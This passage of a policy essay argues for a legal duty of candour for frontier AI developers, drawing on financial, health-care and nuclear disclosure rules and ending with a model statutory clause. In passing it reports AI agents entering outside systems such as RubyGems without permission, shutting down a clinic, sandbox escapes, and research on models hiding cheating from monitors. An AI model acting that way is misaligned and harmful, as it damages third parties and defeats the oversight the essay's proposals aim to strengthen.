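The FCA could punish Nagy personally because managers have their own duty to be open with it. In another case, it fined the deputy chief executive of the fund manager H2O about £1 million and banned him from financial services for deliberately misleading the regulator (FCA's *H2O Deputy CEO fined £1m and banned from financial services*). H2O had falsified documents during the investigation, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA censures H2O AM LLP for "extremely serious" Principle 11 breach* (2024). The company avoided a fine, partly because it agreed to pay investors €250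 million.

Close supervision does not always prevent concealment either. In March 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks for financial soundness, fined the Bank of London and its parent £2 million for several breaches, including the bank's breach of a rule almost identical to Principle 11. The bank's leaders had not told regulators about crisis talks in 2024 to prepare for insolvency (Mishcon de Reya's *PRA fines The Bank of London for failing to act with integrity*). The fine would have been as high as £12 million if the bank could have afforded it (Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines Bank of London £2m for failings*).

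### Are British firms more candid as a result?

The fines show that the regulators enforce the principle, but not how often firms obey it. The FCA's *2026 fines* (2026) lists 19 fines up to 30 September, and only the two against Dolfin's former managers cite a failure to be open and cooperative. The small number could mean that most firms are candid, but it could equally mean that the FCA seldom discovers concealment or prefers charges that are easier to prove.

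Lawyers' advice is some evidence that the principle has changed behaviour. Caws writes in *Silence isn't golden* that British regulatory lawyers consistently advise clients to be open, because failing to disclose a problem is often more damaging than the problem itself. The court in the Safavian case observed that American lawyers commonly advise clients to volunteer nothing. This contrast fits the difference in the law, but Caws is describing lawyers' advice, which some clients presumably ignore.

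### Candour towards patients

Health-care providers in England owe their duty of candour mainly to patients rather than to a regulator. Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry into serious neglect at Stafford Hospital, recommended a statutory duty in 2013. The duty, set out in Regulation 20 of the rules for health and care providers, has applied to NHS bodies since November 2014 and to other registered providers since April 2015.

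Providers must act "in an open and transparent way" with patients about their care. If something unexpected goes wrong and causes serious enough harm, the provider must tell the patient as soon as reasonably practicable, explain what it knows, apologise, and follow up in writing. If the patient has died or cannot make decisions, the provider must tell someone who can lawfully act for them. The duty generally does not cover near misses.

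A duty of this kind, applied to AI, would have required OpenAI to contact RubyGems and Services Australia directly once it knew what its agents had done. The dentist whose clinic an agent shut down would at least learn whose agent it was. The duty would do nothing about a dangerous capability that had not yet harmed anyone.

Enforcement has been light. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects English health and care providers, can impose a fixed penalty of £1,250 or prosecute, but the maximum fine for an offence is £2,500. It issued its first fixed penalty in 2019, to a hospital trust in Bradford that had taken too long to apologise to a baby's family.

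The first prosecution came in 2020, after a 91-year-old woman died following a procedure in Plymouth that perforated her oesophagus. The hospital trust admitted that it had not been open with her family or apologised promptly. The court fined it £1,600 and ordered it to pay almost £11,000 in costs. In 2021 a court fined the private hospital company Spire £5,000 for not being open with four patients of a surgeon in Leeds. Hospitals with budgets of hundreds of millions of pounds have little financial reason to fear such fines.

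A government review published findings in November 2024 that suggest poor compliance. Of the 261 people and organisations that responded, only about 40% thought the purpose of the duty was clear and well understood, and 23% thought providers complied correctly when an incident occurred. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, and the review collected opinions rather than checking how many harmed patients had received an honest account. Even so, these answers are better evidence about candour than the number of prosecutions.

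Investigators have also found serious failures since the duty began. Bill Kirkup's 2022 report on maternity care in East Kent, which covered 2009 to 2020, described a trust that repeatedly denied problems and put its reputation first. He recommended that the government reconsider introducing a law to forbid public bodies from denying problems, deflecting blame or concealing information.

### The Hillsborough Law

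The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would create a duty of candour for public bodies and officials. It is named after the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police altered officers' statements afterwards and blamed the fans. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two former officers and a solicitor over the changes. He ruled that altering statements for a public inquiry could not be perverting the course of justice, because the inquiry was not a court.

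The bill would require officials to help inquiries, inquests and certain investigations with candour. Someone who breached this duty intentionally or recklessly, in a way that could obstruct an inquiry, could go to prison for up to two years. A separate offence would cover misleading the public. The government introduced the bill in September 2025, but in January 2026 it postponed the remaining debates in the House of Commons after a dispute over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services.

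The bill's main duty, like the one in *Orkem*, would begin with an investigation, so it is narrower than Principle 11. It would also cover private companies only in limited circumstances, such as when they carry out public work. The bill would be more relevant to the officials who oversee AI, who might otherwise be tempted to hide that they had missed a developer's warning.

### The American nuclear rule

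The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the oldest of these duties. In the 1970s it punished a Virginia power company for not reporting evidence of a geological fault under a planned nuclear plant. A federal appeals court agreed in 1978 that leaving out important information could count as a false statement, even if the company had not meant to deceive anyone. The NRC later wrote separate rules for accuracy and for volunteering information.

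The resulting regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, dates from 1987. Its first part requires the information a licence holder gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Its second part requires the licence holder to notify the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with a significant implication for public health, safety or security. The second duty is a catch-all that applies only where no other reporting rule does.

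Under such a rule, the San Francisco developer whose testers reported a dangerous result on a Monday would probably have had until Wednesday to report it. But a company violates the second part only if it has itself identified the information as significant. This brings the test close to subjective good faith, and LawAI's proposed catch-all for near misses has the same weakness. When the NRC adopted the rule, it tried to limit the problem by explaining that a company could not escape the duty by avoiding a formal label, because its actions, such as investigating the matter, could show that it considered the information significant.

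The best-known case concerned Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to check its reactor lid for cracks by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to wait until February, partly by giving a misleading account of earlier inspections. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

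The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, then its largest fine, partly for giving it incomplete and inaccurate information. The company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted two of its former staff of deceiving the NRC. These consequences are far heavier than an English hospital would face. But the rule did not reveal the hole, which workers found during repairs. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

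Research on nuclear regulation in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster points to a similar problem. Juraku and Sugawara, cited in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), found that people in the system had engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. A duty to pass on bad news doesn't help much if neither the company nor the regulator wants to hear it.

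### What made the duties enforceable

The three duties use similarly broad language, so differences in how well they work probably come more from the regulators than from the wording.

| Condition | Principle 11 | Health-care duty | 10 CFR 50.9 | AI regulators in the EU and California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Firms need authorisation | Providers must register | Plants need a licence | No licence for models, though the Commission can restrict or recall them |
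| Continuous supervision | Regular meetings with large firms, much less contact with small ones | Occasional inspections | Inspectors based at each operating plant | Reports and requests for information; the Commission can also test models |
| Personal liability | Managers face fines and bans | Doctors and nurses can lose their registration, but fines usually fall on the provider | Individuals face bans for deliberate misconduct, and prosecution for lying | Fines under SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models fall on companies |
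| Expertise | Specialist supervisors | A 2024 review found too little clinical expertise among inspectors | Engineers who can check a plant's claims | Some specialists at the AI Office; California's reports go to an emergency agency |

The health-care duty shows that the power to withdraw a licence isn't enough to enforce candour. The CQC can in theory close a hospital, but that would harm patients, so the threat is rarely credible. The European Commission could have the same difficulty threatening to recall a model that millions of people and businesses depended on. A temporary limit on new features or on the riskiest uses would be easier to impose, and a company would have more reason to take it seriously.

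Continuous supervision is probably the most important condition that AI regulators lack. Prudential had a regular meeting with its regulator, and its silence there was obvious in hindsight. Nuclear operators have inspectors walking around their plants. AI regulators have no comparable view of the models that companies use internally, as Kierans and colleagues also point out. The Commission's power to test models and its secure channel for whistleblowers would help, but neither would replace officials who routinely see a company's test results.

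Personal liability would be easier to add. A legislature could require each frontier developer to name a senior executive responsible for telling regulators about dangerous capabilities and incidents, with fines or a ban for serious failures. The executive might discourage staff from writing things down, though. Liability can also fall on the wrong people. The two FirstEnergy employees whom juries convicted were an engineer and an engineering manager, not top executives.

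Expertise will take longer to build, but the AI Office is better placed than California because it already has some safety specialists. California's Office of Emergency Services would need technical staff, or help from another agency, to recognise an evasive summary.

An AI regulator with those resources could also measure candour more directly than regulators in these other fields have. It could test a random sample of models itself, or inspect the developer's logs, and compare the results with what the developer had already reported. The share of serious findings that the developer had volunteered would be a rough measure of its candour. This measure would miss any danger that the regulator's testers also failed to find, but unlike a count of fines, it would not improve just because the regulator had stopped looking.

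## Could a court or regulator enforce the standard?

A court or regulator could probably enforce a good-faith duty against AI developers if a legislature wrote it into a statute with clear examples. Courts and agencies in other fields have found workable ways to handle vagueness and proof. Discovering that a company has withheld something is harder, and California's fines are too small to matter much to a large developer.

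### Fair notice

People should be able to find out what the law forbids before the state punishes them for it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings that two television networks had broken indecency rules, because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts. The Court did not rule whether the indecency standard itself was too vague. American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, since a company can get legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means.

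EU competition law shows that an open standard can support large fines. It forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, gives a few examples, and leaves the Commission and the courts to decide what else counts as abuse. In 2005 the Commission fined AstraZeneca €60 million, partly for misleading patent offices to extend protection for its ulcer drug Losec. No earlier decision had treated such conduct as an abuse. AstraZeneca argued that it had relied in good faith on a defensible reading of the law, but the EU's courts held that it should have told the patent offices which reading it was using. They reduced the fine to €52.5 million, but not on the ground that this kind of abuse was new.

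A statute on AI could give better notice than that. A closed list of reportable events would be clearest, but it would miss cases like OpenAI's agents posting on the German wiki. A bare duty of good faith would cover that case, but developers would have to guess what else it covered. The best compromise is an open duty with listed examples and official guidance, much like the FCA's approach. The regulator could fine a company immediately for failing to report a listed event, but would have to issue a warning before fining it over anything else. If the regulator published its warnings without confidential details, other developers would learn from them.

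If the regulator must give a warning before it can impose a penalty, each company could conceal one new kind of problem without being penalized. The statute should therefore let the regulator skip the warning when a company withheld a fact deliberately. A company that hid a test result to stop officials from acting on it cannot plausibly claim that it didn't know the result mattered. Developers should also be able to ask the regulator in advance whether something is reportable, and rely on the answer if they provided the relevant facts.

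### Proving that a company knew

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would start linking its users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and it fined the company €110 million in 2017. Facebook said that it had acted in good faith and that the errors were unintentional, but the Commission did not have to disprove this, because negligence was enough for a fine.

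The San Francisco developer that got the dangerous test result on Monday would leave similar records. Investigators might find the testers' dated report, a log of who opened it, messages about whether to mention it to the state, and a draft summary with a deleted sentence. To apply an objective test, the regulator would mainly need the testers' report and the summary the company filed. A subjective test would also require the messages or the draft to show what managers were thinking, and such evidence might not exist if careful managers discussed the matter only by phone.

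An objective test also works better when knowledge is spread across a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew, so the bank could be convicted even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts. German courts similarly expect a company to record important information and pass it to the staff who need it. But when a claim under section 826 of the Civil Code requires intent, they have refused to establish it by combining what several innocent employees separately knew.

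A legislature could also shift part of the burden of proof. The regulator would first have to show that the company had a significant fact in its files and did not report it. The company would then have to explain why a careful developer would have left it out. SB 53 already does something similar for whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

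The regulator should still have to complete the first step, because no company could prove that it had hidden nothing. The European Court of Human Rights also allows presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits. The company should have to explain only facts, since forcing it to admit a breach would violate *Orkem*.

A recent report by Anthropic shows how close some cases would be. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"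 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, and the company showed the rest of its assessment to an outside critic. SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements would probably protect the company. A German court might still ask why Anthropic expressed more confidence in public than in private, as it would question a seller whose rental figures were accurate but misleading. A sensible regulator would ask for a correction and reserve fines for companies that show no outsider their private assessments.

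### The incentive not to write things down

If a regulator can use a company's files to prove that it withheld information, the company has a reason to keep fewer files. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice with the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. The engineer means to help, but the email may later help someone suing the company. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel system was dangerous.

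Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to document their risk assessments, safeguards, security measures and monitoring, among other things. Authorities would get the full documents and the public redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed in February 2025, including the EU and the United States, had adopted such comparisons.

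A law requiring developers to write risk assessments would help, because the absence of a required document is itself evidence. But the law could not ensure that the assessments were frank, and staff could still discuss the worst results in unrecorded calls. Comparing developers' records would be most useful in these cases. If three developers each recorded dozens of sandbox escapes in a quarter and a fourth with similar models recorded none, a court could reasonably suspect that the fourth was not looking for escapes or not recording them.

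Companies can also claim legal privilege to keep an investigation report from a regulator, a possibility Casper and colleagues do not discuss. American courts don't always accept the claim. After a hacker stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because Mandiant would have done much the same work without a lawsuit. By that reasoning, a developer's routine capability tests would rarely be privileged, even if it included a lawyer in all its emails about them.

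A genuinely privileged analysis is harder to deal with, because a company that shares it with a regulator may also have to give it to private claimants, as happened in *McKesson*. Congress solved this problem for banks by letting them show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. An AI statute could copy that rule.

### Employees who report

A company's employees are the people most likely to know about a breach. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, including SB 53, and reports it to the government or to a suitable person inside the company. SB 53 also protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. Covered employees are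 those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

LawAI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not seem to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether "covered" employees include most people who work on security or only a small safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often use contractors to test models. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but according to the California Assembly (2025), lawmakers removed them in the final amendments.

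In the Monday example, the company breaks no provision of SB 53 by staying silent that week, so an engineer outside the safety team who told the Attorney General about the test would have no clear protection. A statutory duty of candour would change this, because the silence would be a violation that any employee could report. This may be one of the most useful effects of a general duty, and it would not require the regulator to bring any cases.

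Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel where covered employees can report dangers. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. The channel would give a later investigator a dated record of what the directors knew. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no protection under SB 53 if the company worked out who they were.

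The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, but how much the employee could win is uncertain. LawAI expects damages to be available, while Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or compensation. Luskin prefers a federal bill proposed by Senator Charles Grassley in 2025, which would cover contractors and protect people who report a possible danger in good faith, even if the danger doesn't threaten a minimum number of deaths. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers contractors, but it would probably give little help to someone fired in San Francisco.

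### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could matter. Evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. The problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so evaluators could not have caught them.

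Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

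METR's report of 5 November showed how much redactions can remove. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

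That is a legitimate concern, and METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing and describe the gaps. But readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR said that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was missing no important information except where the report noted it.

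OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

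| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Staff interviews, internal data and the private risk report | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Six staff, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
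| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who investigated the RubyGems attack, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the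 relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's publication limits also exclude the models that regulators know least about. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, but its published terms do not mention sending them to a regulator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

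Gyges is right about authority, but evaluators could still be useful witnesses. METR was able to compare Anthropic's public claims with its private estimates, which an investigation into a breach of candour would require. A statute could require developers to let evaluators send their unredacted findings to the regulator, and protect evaluators from losing access for doing so.

### What a breach would cost

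The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a civil penalty for large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include missing or inadequate documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents, and failures to follow the company's own framework. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

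Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in $1 million in about eight minutes, and the equivalent of the maximum state fine for retaliating against a whistleblower in less than five seconds. These figures are revenue rather than profit, but they show how little the fines would affect a decision about when to release a model.

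| Sanction | Maximum | At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes of revenue |
| SB 53 before its final amendments | $10 million | About 78 minutes |
| AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 11 days, if revenue were steady |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have allowed heavier fines, up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, a first violation could have cost $100 million.

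The AI Act's fines are much larger, but their limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so they can be small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would cap the fine at $168 million, less than Anthropic's revenue for a single day in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission must also show that the company broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It could not impose a fine merely because the company withheld a fact that no provision required it to disclose.

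California's fines could be large if a court counted many separate violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted roughly 275,000 violations, including individual brochures and other communications. A court would find it harder to count so many violations under SB 53, because a developer files only a few documents a year and very few people read a confidential summary.

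Orders may therefore be more effective than fines. A court could order a company to correct a statement or hand over test logs, and the European Commission can restrict a model or require its recall. In competition cases, the Commission can impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it supplies the information requested. At Anthropic's third-quarter turnover, the maximum would be about $9 million a day. The AI Act has no equivalent for model providers, although daily payments would suit cases where a developer kept giving incomplete answers.

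These fines fall only on companies, so a legislature could also require a senior executive to sign each quarterly summary, as American chief executives sign their companies' accounts. Executives who have to sign usually ask their staff for written confirmation first. This would bring bad results to the executive's attention and leave evidence if the executive ignored them.

### Would reputation and lawsuits do more?

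A developer might reply that it fears bad publicity and private lawsuits far more than a $1 million fine. Investors and customers do punish a company that cheats them, but they seem to care much less when the victims are strangers. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues estimated in 2008 that when American regulators accused companies of misreporting their accounts, the damage to the companies' reputations cost them over seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined. But Karpoff and other colleagues had found in 2005 that companies that broke environmental laws lost little beyond the legal costs.

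The people harmed by a dangerous AI model may well have no dealings with its developer. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the same quarter in which it disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations. Nobody can say what it would have earned otherwise, but customers clearly did not desert it. This weakens the case for relying on reputation, though it should also reassure companies that they can be candid without driving customers away. Lawsuits are a more serious threat, as OpenAI has found, but they usually begin after someone has suffered harm and discovered who caused it.

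Raising every penalty would not solve the problem either, because companies may respond by hiding more. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of AI training, where penalising only the cheating that a monitor detects can favour concealed cheating.

Suppose disclosing a problem would cost a company D, including lost sales and any fine for the problem itself. If the company conceals the problem, the regulator finds out with probability p, and the company then pays D plus a penalty C for the concealment. Disclosure costs no more than concealment, on average, if D ≤ p(D + C), which means that C must be at least D(1 − p) ÷ p.

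A company of Anthropic's size might expect disclosure to delay a product by a week and cost it 5% of that week's revenue, or about $65 million. If the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the penalty for concealment must be at least $260 million on top of that loss. If the regulator would also fine the company $35 million for the problem it disclosed, the cost of disclosure rises to $100 million and the minimum penalty to $400 million. Harsh fines for reported problems therefore make concealment more tempting. If the chance of detection rose to one in two and the regulator waived the $35 million fine, a $65 million penalty would be enough. A legislature should therefore punish concealment heavily, treat promptly reported problems leniently, and spend money on detection. The numbers are invented, but SB 53's $1 million limit would be far too low under any of these assumptions.

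### A model clause

A statute could put these ideas into a clause like this:

> A frontier developer must deal with the regulator honestly, openly and with fair regard for public safety. Without being asked, it must tell the regulator any fact it knows about a model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards or incidents that a careful developer would expect to affect the regulator's decisions. In particular, it must report within three working days of learning that (a) it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework; (b) its model has entered an outside system without permission; or (c) something it told the regulator is materially misleading. A developer knows a fact if a member of its testing, security or safety staff knows it, or if a reasonable search of its records would have revealed it. If the regulator shows that the developer knew a significant fact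 and did not report it, the developer must show why a careful developer would have left it out. The regulator may fine a breach of the three-day reporting rule immediately, up to 3% of the developer's annual worldwide revenue. It must give a written warning before fining any other breach, unless the developer deliberately withheld the fact. It may not fine a developer for a problem that the developer reported fully and on time, unless the developer had failed to fix the same cause after an earlier report. The regulator must keep reports confidential unless public safety requires disclosure. A developer that shares a privileged document with the regulator keeps the privilege against everyone else.

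The table shows how an enforcer could apply the main phrases and what a developer's lawyers would probably dispute.

| Words | How an enforcer could apply them | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "honestly, openly and with fair regard" | As a guide to reading the other paragraphs | Almost everything, so the regulator should not fine anyone under paragraph 1 alone |
| "a careful developer would expect" | Compare official guidance and what other developers reported | Whether any common practice exists for a new kind of risk |
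| "can no longer rule out" | Compare test logs and meeting minutes with the framework | How much doubt is enough, and whether the company set the threshold too high |
| "entered an outside system without permission" | Check network logs and ask the system's owner | Whether opening a badly secured public page counts |
| "materially misleading" | Put the old statement beside the new result | Whether the difference would have changed an official's decision |
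| "a reasonable search" | Review the company's search procedures and those of its competitors | How thoroughly a company must search billions of agent runs |
| "deliberately" | Look for deleted drafts, or messages about keeping quiet | What managers intended, which matters only if the regulator wants to skip the warning |

In the United States, paragraph 2 is the part most open to legal challenge, both for vagueness and for compelling speech. A legislature could provide that the other paragraphs remain in force if a court strikes down paragraph 2.

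A court or regulator would rely mostly on paragraph 3 of the clause. The San Francisco developer would have until Thursday to report Monday's test result, and its lawyers would have little to dispute. The RubyGems case would be harder. If researchers were right that the agents belonged to OpenAI, those agents entered someone else's system in May, but OpenAI may not have noticed. The case would then depend on whether a reasonable search would have found the packages that researchers later traced to its agents.
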